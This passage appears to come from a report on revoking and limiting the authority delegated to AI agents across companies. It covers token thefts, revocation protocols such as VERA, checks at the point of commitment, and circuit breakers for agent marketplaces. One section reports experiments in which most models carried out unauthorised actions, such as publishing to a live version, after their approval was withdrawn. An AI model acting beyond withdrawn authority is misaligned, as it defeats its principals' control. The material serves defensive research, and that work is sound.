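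Before the agent acts, separate software checks the action against the delegation, the owner's rules, and a description from the receiving website or service of what the action does and whether anyone can reverse it. Each check ends in permit, review or deny, and the strictest result applies. A person can approve an action that needs review, but that approval can't widen the delegation. The software also produces a signed receipt that identifies the delegation and the version of the rules it used, so that an outsider can check the decision later.

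This would fix several of the problems above. A thief who copied Monday's credential could not use it on Tuesday. In the hardware example, the manager could add a rule against purchases above $10,000, and it would apply to the agent from the next cycle, even though the delegation still allowed $20,000. Kaul and colleagues describe changes as reaching the cycles that follow, so how soon the rule took effect would depend on the length of the cycle. A company whose agents negotiate for days would want to divide each negotiation into short cycles rather than treat it as one task.

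AgentBound also makes short-lived credentials more practical by reissuing them automatically. Reid and colleagues note that where no central provider can announce that a credential is no longer valid, current systems use credentials that expire quickly. This suits long-running agents badly, because somebody has to keep reissuing their credentials.

However, automatic reissue does not stop an agent that everyone has forgotten. Suppose the standing delegation lasts a year, the agent works every day, and the head of buying leaves after 60 days. The system will issue 305 more daily credentials. Each will be narrow in scope and tied to the latest version of the rules, but nobody will have edited those rules since she left. Her signature on the standing delegation will still be genuine. Short lifetimes help protect the retailer against stolen credentials, but automatic renewal removes an occasion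 on which somebody might have asked whether the company still needed the agent.

An approval rule or a fixed expiry date could stop the agent sooner. If the rules send some orders to the head of buying for approval, those requests would go unanswered and the agent would stall. The delay would be a nuisance, but it would probably be the first sign that the agent had no supervisor. A fixed expiry date works well unless the new head of buying signs a renewal request along with fifty others.

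The retailer could also make the delegation hold only while the personnel records show that the head of buying is still in her job. *Overlaying Governance* includes delegations that depend on a condition in this way, such as the employee being inside the company's network. Her resignation would then suspend the agent without anyone having to remember to do it. The kettle orders would stop too, unless her successor had already signed a new grant, so the retailer would have to plan for the handover.

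It is too early to know how well AgentBound works, because Kaul and colleagues describe a benchmark for it but leave the results to a later release. They assume that the agent can't bypass the checking software and that nobody steals the signing keys, and they don't try to prevent hidden instructions from manipulating the agent. They also leave arrangements between several organisations to future work, so the design doesn't yet specify what should happen to the token on the manufacturer's server.

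### The tokens that Drift held

A theft in August 2025 showed how much access a partner's stored tokens can give. Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, ran Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. To pass information to those companies' systems, Drift held tokens for their accounts with Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

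Thieves got hold of these tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by Google's security researchers, reports that the thieves used them to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other services. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. SC Media made the stronger claim that the attack had affected more than 700.

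Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Drift on its website. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the thieves logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August with the credential that Salesloft's integration used. They spent several days studying how the account worked, then returned on 17 August and copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft cancelled the Salesforce connections on 20 August. Salesloft and Salesforce told Cloudflare about the misuse on 23 August, six days after the theft.

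Nobody at Cloudflare had to approve anything new that August, because the connection it had already approved was enough. The Hacker News explains that traffic from an approved integration doesn't set off login alarms and looks like normal automation. Salesloft later traced the breach to an intruder who had reached its account on GitHub, a service for storing code, as early as March. Cloudflare could not have seen that intrusion in its own records.

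The stolen text contained more credentials. Customers who ask for technical help sometimes paste keys or logs into a support message, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen cases. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. If the thieves had used one, the failure would have spread again, from Cloudflare to a customer that might never have heard of Drift.

The thieves may have tried this elsewhere. On 9 August, three days before they got into Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, but it was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, but suggests it could have come from another Drift customer the thieves had broken into earlier.

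Salesloft first indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They advised customers to treat every token that Drift held as potentially compromised. After a week of investigation, the people cleaning up still did not know everything the chat agent could reach.

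The Drift case is evidence about only one stage of a delegation, when a partner's database holds a copy of it. Companies such as Cloudflare still wanted their chat agent, and none of these accounts cites an approver's departure as a cause. Thieves misused the tokens, and the chat agent made no decisions in the theft.

### Two forgotten permissions in 2026

A case from June 2026 is closer to a delegation that outlived its purpose. Klue sells market intelligence and connects to its customers' sales systems. According to Huntress, a security company and Klue customer, intruders entered Klue's systems on 11 June with a long-dormant credential (summarised in Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected*, 2026). Klue had created the credential to prototype a connection to another company's product, and then abandoned the prototype.

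The intruders installed code that collected the tokens customers had given Klue for Salesforce, Google Drive, Slack and other services. They used those tokens to copy data from customers' sales systems. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) describes a post in which Klue's chief executive told customers that the company had noticed unauthorised activity on 12 June. A general alert followed on 13 June but did not identify the affected customers, according to Huntress. Some of Huntress's staff received an extortion email on 16 June.

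Klue had no use for the abandoned credential and could have withdrawn it without losing anything. The kettle retailer's credential, by contrast, is used to place useful orders every day. Klue's was probably also easier to overlook, since nobody complains about a prototype that has stopped running. Most of this account comes from a victim that sells security services. Klue has confirmed the breach and says it plans to strengthen its credential management.

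In the other case, Vercel, which hosts websites, had apparently never decided to grant the access. One of its employees signed up for an AI office tool from Context.ai with a work account and gave it "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai said that Vercel was not its customer and that Vercel's settings appeared to have let the employee do this (The Hacker News, 2026). An intruder obtained a token from Context.ai and used it to get into Vercel's Google Workspace. Paganini (2026) reports that the intruder took over the employee's account and reached some internal systems and a limited amount of customer-related data.

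If that employee had resigned the month before, a careful manager could have checked every supplier contract without finding Context.ai, because Vercel had no contract with it and so no renewal date to prompt a review. The only records of the relationship were a permission in Vercel's Google settings and a token held by a company Vercel did not deal with.

### How many agents have no owner

No published survey seems to count AI agents or credentials whose owner has gone. The nearest figure comes from Moltbook. A report by Reid and colleagues, funded by the Australian government, cites security researchers who could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person.

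One person can register 88 agents and remain responsible for all of them, so the figure does not show that nearly all of those agents lacked an owner. Reid and colleagues treat it as a sign of fabricated identities. Moltbook also let the public register agents freely, so the figure is weak evidence about companies, where somebody usually needs a budget before an agent can buy anything.

Such credentials could build up as managers leave. Suppose 15% of the managers who approve delegations leave each year, and nobody reviews what they approved. After three years, the approvers of 39% of the original delegations would have left the company, and after five years the share would be 56%. If every delegation lapsed after a year unless a current manager renewed it, the share would never be much above 15%. Staff turnover varies between companies, and some reassign delegations when people leave, so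 these figures are only illustrative.

Annual renewal has the same weakness as approving single orders. A manager who receives a list of 200 credentials every December may well tick them all without checking. It would be better to send a few at a time, when the approver has resigned, a contract has ended or a credential has gone unused for months. The manager would also need to know what each credential is for, which is a good reason to write down its purpose when somebody first approves it.

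A company could check its own exposure with fairly little effort by comparing its live credentials with its staff list and its records of use. By checking the staff list, the kettle retailer would find its purchasing agent soon after the head of buying left. By checking the records of use, Klue would probably have found its abandoned prototype. The copy on the manufacturer's server is harder to find, because the retailer would first need a record that its helper agent had handed it over.

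## Withdrawing authority across a chain of firms

Suppose the retailer finds every credential it knows about. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the new head of buying deletes the purchasing agent's tokens, and the ordering system confirms the deletion. The helper agent still has its own token for orders up to $10,000, and the manufacturer's server still holds one for top-up orders. An order the purchasing agent sent at 8:59 is waiting in the manufacturer's queue. The sales agent has also booked trucks for the kettles the retailer ordered on Friday.

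OAuth's revocation standard is part of the problem because it withdraws one token at a time. Chen and Su (2026), who propose an extension to the standard, point out that when an agent loses its token, its sub-agents' tokens stay valid.

Cancelling the tasks doesn't solve the problem either. A2A and MCP both let a caller cancel a task, but *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) says that a reply confirming the cancellation doesn't prove the underlying work has stopped. The task may already have put a message in a queue, and another program may act on it an hour later.

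*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the effect of withdrawing authority depends on how far each operation has progressed. The retailer can stop a helper that has not yet ordered anything, but it can't take back data that a partner has already received. Some orders fall between these two cases because the retailer doesn't know their outcome. The paper recommends keeping a record of each of these orders and the authority behind it until the outcome is clear. Otherwise, a replacement agent might order another 2,000 kettles while the first 2,000 are on their way.

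### Which agents should lose authority

Agents often share helpers, so it isn't always obvious who should lose authority. Suppose two of the retailer's agents, one that buys kitchen goods and one that buys Christmas gifts, have both delegated authority to the same helper, which collects quotes for them. If the retailer withdraws the kitchen delegation and cuts off the helper and everything below it, gift buying stops too.

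A clean-up can also withdraw too little authority. If the helper got its authority only from the kitchen agent, then both the helper and the manufacturer's sales agent, which got its token from the helper, should lose their authority. A clean-up that covers only the retailer's own agents would miss the sales agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule that handles both cases. They draw delegations as arrows between agents, starting from roots, which are sources of authority that everyone accepts from the outset, such as the head of buying. If G is the whole diagram, reach(G) is the set of agents that can trace their authority back to a root. When a company withdraws the delegation e, the agents that should lose authority are:

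T(e) = reach(G) − reach(G − e)

The software lists every agent that has authority, deletes one arrow and makes the list again. Any agent missing from the second list loses its authority. The helper keeps its authority if the gift agent still supports it.

The software has to treat simultaneous withdrawals as one set. Suppose the kitchen and gift departments both withdraw their delegations to the helper on the same afternoon. Software that handled each withdrawal separately would count the other department's support each time and leave the helper running with none. Liu and colleagues tested separate handling on 39,991 randomly generated sets of two to four withdrawals, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of them. A company cleaning up after an intrusion would probably withdraw many delegations together, so it could easily run into this problem.

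VERA also specifies what evidence the companies exchange. The company that grants a delegation signs it, and the company that receives it signs an updated list of every delegation its agent has accepted. The granting company withdraws a delegation by signing a notice. Partners then receive a proof that contains an unbroken chain to a root for each agent that keeps its authority, and the complete list of accepted delegations for each agent that loses it. They can check it without contacting a central service. Because the lists are complete, nobody can make an agent look cut off by hiding a delegation that still supports it.

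To test the rule, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and replayed 1,960 single withdrawals on the recorded delegations. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn delegation gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases. Using only one company's records gave the right answer in 49.0%, but missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where an agent at another company should have lost authority. VERA was right every time, as expected, since its rule defines the right answer.

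Shared agents appeared in 13 of the 25 combinations tested, and in 31 of 47 workflow diagrams that the researchers extracted from other developers' LangGraph applications. But the researchers designed the 25 workflows themselves and assigned the agents to different companies, so the tests don't show how often real firms share agents.

Under VERA, one surviving delegation is enough to keep an agent authorised. If the kitchen and gift departments both had to approve the helper's work, the companies would need a different rule. VERA also tracks delegations rather than versions of an agent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) covers agents that change themselves, split into copies or return to an earlier version.

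### When a withdrawal is complete

VERA determines who loses authority, but not what happens to the order in the manufacturer's queue. Zhu and Wang address this with a condition they call root-scoped quiescence. A withdrawn grant meets this condition when it can't cause any new protected action at any service on an agreed list, and the companies have accounted for what it was still causing when they withdrew it. A protected action is one that needs authorisation, such as accepting an order. The agents may still be working under other grants, and orders that the manufacturer has already accepted remain in place.

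The protocol has six steps, shown here for the retailer's withdrawal at 9:00:

1. The retailer enters the withdrawal in a permanent log, and its systems stop issuing authority under the old grant. The same entry fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages that agents have sent to other companies under the grant.
2. Software finds everything that currently relies on the grant, including tokens, queued jobs, timers and reservations. An agent with another sufficient grant can switch to it, but only for the same remaining work. An agent that needs both grants can't continue with one.
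3. Each service sets up a fence at the point where an action becomes final. If the manufacturer does this at 9:01, an order that it accepted at 9:00:30 stands and gets a receipt. The manufacturer refuses an order that reaches the same point at 9:01:10.
4. The companies match up every message on the list from step 1. Each message has a unique identifier, and the receiving company must show that it accepted the message, refused it or let it expire.
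5. Each service signs a report on its fence, its receipts and any work that is still open.
6. Separate software combines the reports. The result is "quiescent" if everything matches, "not quiescent" if it finds remaining work, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. A service's failure to reply never counts as success.

The companies need step 4 because a message in transit may not appear in anyone's list of current work. Suppose the manufacturer sends the carrier a truck booking at 8:59, but a network delay means it doesn't arrive until 9:04. At 9:02 the manufacturer has finished sending and the carrier has received nothing, so both could truthfully report that they have no open work. If the carrier has no fence, it will still send the trucks when the booking arrives.

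Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 cases on simulated services. In the main comparison, a worker program had already scheduled an action when they tried to stop it. The action still went through in both runs where they only cancelled the task, even though the worker had acknowledged the cancellation, and in the one run where they logged the withdrawal but set up no fence. With a fence, the service rejected the action in both runs. It also did so in two further runs where the system had restarted or a program had started with out-of-date information.

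All 17 cases ended as expected, and a separately written checker rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to look valid. These results show that the program follows its design, but not how well the protocol would work between companies, because no real A2A or MCP service took part and the researchers wrote the rules, cases and expected results themselves.

The proof that the protocol never declares a withdrawal complete too early rests on nine assumptions, and the proof that it eventually finishes needs two more. Several of these would be hard to meet between companies. The list of services has to be complete, and every protected action has to pass through one of them. Each service must be able to block the old grant at the final step and report everything relevant that it accepted before then. Every message between companies needs a unique identifier and one recorded outcome.

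If a carrier can neither block late bookings nor list them, its partners can't tell whether it still has any, so the result stays indeterminate. Zhu and Wang treat this as a limit on what any outside observer can know, and better checking software would not overcome it. One such carrier could therefore prevent certification of the whole kettle chain. A shared framework could make fences and receipts a condition of joining, but a retailer that meets an unfamiliar manufacturer in an open environment can't count on them.

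A single service provider can face the same problem internally. *When Does Authorization End?* (2026) shows that a provider's permission records can all show that authority has ended while work the provider accepted earlier still takes effect. The remedy is to block new uses of the authority, then let the earlier work finish before declaring the authority ended.

### Expiry, notices and last-minute checks

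Companies can limit how long old authority lasts in three main ways. They can issue credentials that expire quickly, notify everyone who holds a copy, or check the authority again when making a commitment.

Expiry works even if nobody remembers to withdraw authority. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* describes one variant in which an agent must regularly prove that it is still active, and the credentials of the agents below it lapse if it stops. This limits how long forgotten sub-agents can continue, but it does nothing about a forgotten agent at the top that is still running.

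Notices can take effect sooner. The Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets one company's identity system send a stream of security events to another's. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group*, this is useful because a login system confirms a user's access at the start of a session, but the session may last for days. A companion standard, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines the events and says receivers can use them to restrict access for "human or robotic users", which would include agents. But the retailer has to know who holds its tokens before it can notify them, and the manufacturer has to act on the notice.

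Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, puts the check at the last point where a service can refuse an action. Before the manufacturer records an order, its software confirms that:

- an approval for exactly this order is still in force
- the facts behind the approval, such as the price, haven't changed
- any required earlier steps are complete
- nobody has cancelled the project that the order belongs to

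All of this evidence must relate to the same approval. Suppose the head of buying approves an order at $18 a kettle. The price rises to $20, and she approves the new price but then withdraws that second approval. Software that checks each condition separately might find that the first approval is still in force and the second matches the current price, and so accept an order that nobody now approves.

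Approval faults have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw in which an approval was not valid for what the software did. In 12, the approval had never covered the action. In the other five, the software still relied on the approval after something had changed, for example when someone rewrote an approved script before it ran. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common such faults are among agents in general.

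Checking the approval and committing to the action also have to happen in one indivisible step. If the manufacturer's software reads the approval at 10:00:00 and records the order a second later, it misses any withdrawal made in between. Santos-Grueiro tested this with separate approval and order-handling services. A recheck just before the commitment caught earlier withdrawals, but the action still went through in all 15 runs where the withdrawal came after the recheck.

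Checking the approval and recording the order in one indivisible step is difficult across two companies, because the retailer holds the approval and the manufacturer holds the order book. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the retailer's system would issue a single-use reservation for one exact order, valid for perhaps ten seconds. The manufacturer would use up the reservation in the same step as recording the order. Even with this check at commitment, if the retailer withdrew its approval after issuing the reservation, the manufacturer could still use the reservation until it expired.

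### Why telling the agent is not enough

A company could also tell the agent itself about a withdrawal and rely on it to stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this by giving five models 18 tasks with instructions to make changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, someone withdrew the approval or changed one of the facts behind it. The table shows how often each model completed the task through an unauthorised action when the service did not check.

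| Model | No signal | Notice to the agent | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some of the requests.)

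In the runs without a signal, the models' tools could not reveal some of the changes, so those results are weak evidence of carelessness. The notices were very effective with three of the models. The status tool helped much less, mainly because most models seldom used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12. When Qwen failed despite a notice, it was usually because it had prepared and sent the change together, before the notice could arrive. The service still needs its own check because a notice can arrive too late for a model to act on it.

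A refusal doesn't have to end the agent's work. In a second experiment, agents fixed software bugs and published the results, and someone withdrew their approval to publish to the live version without telling them. The agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published to the live version in all 12 runs where the service didn't check the approval. Their code passed its tests, so a company that looked only at the finished work would have noticed nothing wrong. In 12 runs with the check, none of them published to the live version. In 11 of those runs, they published to a test environment, which their instructions had named as an alternative and for which they had separate approval. A retailer could tell its agent to save a refused order as a draft in the same way.

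Shu reports that a reimplementation of Santos-Grueiro's design for these checks accepted invalid actions in 44.5% of cases. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and final step. Both results could be right, because software can only enforce conditions included in the policy.

### What a delay exposes

Suppose an agent makes 20 commitments a minute worth $500 each, or $10,000 a minute, and the retailer withdraws the agent's authority. The table shows the value of the commitments the agent could still make afterwards.

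| Method | Longest time the authority survives | Value of new commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Token with 60 minutes left, no notice | 60 minutes | $600,000 |
| Token with 5 minutes left, no notice | 5 minutes | $50,000 |
| Notice that takes effect in 2 minutes | 2 minutes | $20,000 |
| Check at commitment with 10-second reservations | 10 seconds | About $1,700 |

These figures leave out work already waiting at a partner. If the manufacturer has 50 of the agent's orders in its queue, they add $25,000, which brings the exposure with a two-minute notice to $45,000. A notice that only stops the manufacturer from accepting new messages would not stop these orders. A fence or a check at the final step would, except for any orders that already had a valid reservation.

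Delays can also add up. Liu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate of commitments by the sum of a credential's lifetime and the time a withdrawal takes to arrive. The same reasoning applies to stored lists of withdrawals. If the manufacturer's systems refresh their copy only every five minutes and a notice takes two minutes to arrive, the old authority could remain in use for seven minutes, allowing $70,000 of commitments.

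Notices can also go missing. If one in 20 never arrives, the average exposure with a 60-minute token is $49,000 (95% of $20,000 plus 5% of $600,000). With a 10-minute token, it falls to $24,000, so a company that sends notices still has good reason to keep its tokens short-lived.

These amounts are the value of commitments. Actual losses could be much smaller, because the retailer may want some of the orders and the manufacturer may agree to cancel others.

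### What faster withdrawal costs

A credential that lasts five minutes needs 288 renewals a day. If the renewal service fails for ten minutes, every agent that depends on it stops. A credential can also expire after an agent has ordered kettles but before it has arranged delivery. Automatic renewal makes short lifetimes practical, but as with AgentBound, it also keeps forgotten agents running.

Very short reservations can also block legitimate orders. Santos-Grueiro had 16 programs make requests at once, with the approval and order-handling services on separate machines in the same data-centre zone. When each program worked on its own record, 96.75% of requests finished within a 100-millisecond limit, and all finished within a 300-millisecond limit. When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one in 16 requests succeeded, because the first change made the other approvals out of date,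 and longer reservations did not help. Agents that all place orders against one stock figure could have this problem constantly, so a company would need to choose carefully which facts an approval depends on.

A central service that checks every order creates other risks. If it fails, partners must either refuse all orders, which stops trade, or accept them unchecked, which lets through orders placed under withdrawn authority. Its operator can also see who is buying what from whom, and could profit from that information if it is a marketplace that sells its own goods.

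With VERA, partners check signed evidence they already hold, so they don't need to ask a central service about each order. But the proofs in its tests were still 65% to 69% of the size of the full delegation record. A manufacturer might have to reveal which carriers it uses, and the retailer could then approach them directly.

Fast withdrawal might also let a rival kitchen shop stop the retailer's ordering on the busiest day of the year, if it could forge a withdrawal. In tests, VERA's software rejected all 500 withdrawals signed with an unauthorised key. A rival would therefore have to steal the retailer's key or trick an employee into signing.

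Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, a withdrawn grant never becomes active again, so a successfully forged withdrawal would be slow to repair. The retailer would have to issue a new grant and move its agents onto it.

The manufacturer could phone the retailer to confirm each withdrawal, but in the example, a ten-minute call would allow another $100,000 of commitments. The manufacturer would do better to hold new orders during the call. If the withdrawal is false, the orders go ahead ten minutes late.

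### Standards in late 2026

Standards for notices are the most advanced. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) announced final versions of the Shared Signals Framework, CAEP and a third specification. Companies first tested their products against the final framework and CAEP that October, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025).

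Companies also need to agree on which optional parts of these standards to support. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) sets out these details, including how the systems authorise each other. *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (OpenID Foundation, 2026) reports that public review began in July, but that in September the working group decided to revise the text and restart the review. The new reviews take 15 and then 60 days, so the profile could not become final before the end of November.

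Standards for chains of delegation are further behind. Most of this work takes place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the OAuth group received a new charter in June that explicitly covers agents acting for users, and that there are several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation. These drafts are proposals, not agreed standards, and each lapses after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. Chen and Su's draft on withdrawing sub-agents' tokens was due to expire on 29 October 2026. The IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026) criticises many of these efforts for developing in isolation.

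*OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) notes that OAuth tokens can already record that one agent delegated to a second, which delegated to a third. This could help the retailer trace its copies. Getting everyone in the chain to act on a withdrawal is harder. In March, *DAAP* (IETF, 2026), another individual draft, included both cascading withdrawal and real-time event streaming. By August, *DAAP* (Kumar, 2026) had left event delivery to separate specifications, which would need their own security analysis.

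The drafts on delegation between organisations are still at the stage of defining the problem. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) lists requirements and observes that existing mechanisms assume one trust domain and only a few steps of delegation. A retailer and a manufacturer that want a withdrawal of authority to take effect at both companies therefore have to agree on most of the details themselves, including who keeps the list of tokens and how quickly each side must act on a notice.

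## Limits and automatic halts between firms

Somebody has to notice a problem before the retailer can withdraw an agent's authority. On the night of the ten kettle orders nobody did, so even a very fast way of withdrawing authority would have gone unused. A spending limit or an automatic halt can work without anyone noticing the problem or identifying its cause, because it is triggered when a measured quantity grows too large.

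Companies can apply such controls at four levels.

| Level | What it measures | What triggers action | Who may act | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own agent | Orders, spending, tool use | The agent reaches its cap | The company | Faulty orders below the cap |
| One counterparty | Value at stake with that counterparty, odd behaviour | An exposure limit or a failed check | Either company, on its own side | The same fault arriving through someone else |
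| A platform | Activity across all members | Thresholds in the platform's rules | The operator | Slow faults, and deals made elsewhere |
| Several platforms | Warnings from each platform | No agreed trigger yet | Each operator, for its own platform only | Anything that moves to a platform still running |

### Caps on a company's own agent

A company can install the first kind of control without anyone else's agreement. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on how fast an agent acts, how much it consumes in total and how often it uses its tools. They call these agent-level circuit breakers, which are rules that automatically slow or stop activity when a measured quantity passes a threshold. The limits can cover a single agent or a group that works together, so that helper agents don't each get a full allowance.

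Suppose the retailer had capped its purchasing agent's spending at $80,000 a day. The first two kettle orders come to $72,000 and go through. A third would bring the total to $108,000, so the software blocks it and alerts a person. If the first order was genuine, the manufacturer receives one unwanted order instead of nine.

If the cap resets at midnight, the agent can place two orders in the evening and two more in the early morning, for a total of $144,000. A cap on spending over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

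Reid and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds are hard to set. A cap slightly above normal spending would stop the agent in the weeks before Christmas, when the retailer needs it most. Tight caps also cause frequent false alarms in a company with many agents. If each of 40 agents reaches its cap for harmless reasons on one day in 100, independently of the others, the company has at least one needless halt on about a third of days. Its staff may then raise the caps or stop reading the alerts.

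A spending cap also doesn't limit what data agents share. An agent can send out a customer list in one message and spend almost nothing, so the retailer would need a separate limit on how many records its agents may send.

### Exposure to each counterparty

Reid and colleagues advise a company whose agents deal with strangers to write a policy on which counterparties are acceptable, how much may be at stake with each (an exposure limit), what proof of identity the company requires, and what behaviour ends the relationship.

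Exposure limits add up, so an agent that may commit $5,000 an hour with each of 40 counterparties may commit $200,000 an hour in total, although no single limit looks dangerous. If a fault makes it commit the maximum with all of them and staff take three hours to notice, the company has made $600,000 of commitments. A total cap of $50,000 an hour would reduce that to $150,000. The most the agent can commit is the total hourly cap or the sum of the separate hourly limits, whichever is lower, multiplied by the number of hours until somebody stops it.

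The separate limits are still useful under a total cap because they prevent one faulty counterparty from using the whole allowance. But ten counterparties at their limits would use all $50,000 and leave nothing for the other 30, so the retailer might reserve part of the total for suppliers it can't do without.

A retailer's total cap doesn't protect its suppliers. Forty retailers could all stay within their caps and together order more kettles than one manufacturer can make. The manufacturer needs its own limit, based on its capacity.

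Exposure limits also depend on knowing who the counterparties are. Reid and colleagues warn of Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. If 20 of the 40 counterparties secretly belong to one owner, that owner's real limit is $100,000 an hour. A company can prevent this by applying the limit to the principal behind the agents. The total cap still applies if the company can't identify that principal.

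A company can quarantine a counterparty that behaves strangely by holding its messages for inspection, without acting on them, while continuing to deal with everyone else. In the kettle example, the manufacturer could hold the repeated orders until the retailer confirmed them, and its other customers would be unaffected.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a similar arrangement for whole markets. Automated monitors would flag suspicious activity, and a second automated system could then place a temporary hold on an account or transaction while it gathers evidence. Human experts would decide only the novel, complex or high-stakes cases. A temporary hold does less damage to an honest company than a ban, so the software can act on weaker evidence.

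Quarantine does not stop anything that has already spread. If the retailer's agent has sent a hidden instruction to both the carrier and the manufacturer, the manufacturer can cut off the retailer and still receive the instruction from the carrier.

### Forced delays

A platform can also delay every transaction. Reid and colleagues suggest a compulsory wait between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, or a clearance period in which a principal can step in before a deal becomes final.

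In the branching model, adding a ten-minute delay to each 30-second hop would stretch 20 hops from ten minutes to three and a half hours. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it, and at three in the morning probably nobody would. If the retailer instead held overnight orders until 9 a.m., one person would see ten identical orders in a row.

Delays matter little for kettles but a lot for fresh fish, so a platform would have to vary them by product. Delays can also keep agents from seeing what other agents are doing. In the earlier electricity example, consumers' agents rush to whichever supplier is cheapest. If each switch takes a day to process, the cheap supplier may not see the rush coming and may keep advertising its low price while more agents join the queue. Reid and colleagues expect delays to dampen such swings. That seems most likely if the supplier can see the waiting requests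 and adjust its price early.

### Slowing a platform in stages

A marketplace operator can see a surge that is spread across 500 companies and looks ordinary to each of them. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose circuit breakers at the marketplace level. Possible triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast.

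The platform's software first responds locally, by raising the cost of each transaction or limiting how often the fastest agents may act. It pauses all non-essential activity only at the last stage. The proposal also divides the market into compartments, and agents in one compartment can reach another only through a monitored gateway. The platform can quarantine a group of agents that suddenly takes over computing power or multiplies.

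A marketplace that normally receives 1,000 orders a minute might use these stages:

- At 2,000 orders a minute, every order waits ten seconds.
- At 3,000, the busiest agents may place only one order a minute.
- At 5,000, the platform accepts no new orders, but companies can still cancel orders and deliver goods.

Under this scheme, a false alarm at the first stage delays each company by ten seconds. Software has to run the stages, because a surge that doubled every 30 seconds would go from 1,000 to 5,000 orders a minute in about 70 seconds.

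In the *Distributional AGI Safety* proposal, a halt automatically triggers analysis of the anomaly, and normal activity resumes once someone has classified it and, if necessary, contained it. Tomašev and colleagues add that overseers must be able to find and stop work that an agent has handed to others. They also want procedures for restarting safely when the halt turns out to have been unnecessary.

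A restart needs care because orders pile up during a halt. After an hour, the marketplace in the example could have 60,000 orders waiting. If it released them all at once, it would immediately pass its own threshold again. If it processed 2,000 a minute while 1,000 new ones arrived, it would need another hour to clear the queue.

Staged halts respond to sudden changes, so they miss slow faults. The retailer's agent placed one kettle order an hour, which would not stand out among 1,000 orders a minute. Only the retailer's own cap or a check at the manufacturer would have caught the fault.

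*Virtual Agent Economies* goes further and considers partly separating agent markets from the rest of the economy. For instance, agents could trade in their own currency, with people supervising its exchange for ordinary money. A crash would then hit the agents' currency first. But Tomašev and colleagues concede that a completely sealed market would be useless. The retailer needs real kettles, and a mistaken order does its damage when the manufacturer buys steel to fill it.

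### The Flash Crash of 2010

Stock and futures exchanges have used automatic halts for decades, and the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 shows what halts can do and where they stop working. That afternoon, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, investigated together and wrote the official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

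The crash began when an investor decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth more than $4 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of its shares. E-minis are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, which summarises the official report, the investor used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

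That rule treats high volume as a sign that the market can absorb more sales. But fast trading firms were buying contracts and quickly reselling them, and every resale counted as volume. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until a minute's volume reaches 40,000, the algorithm speeds up and sells 3,600, although no new buyers want to keep them.

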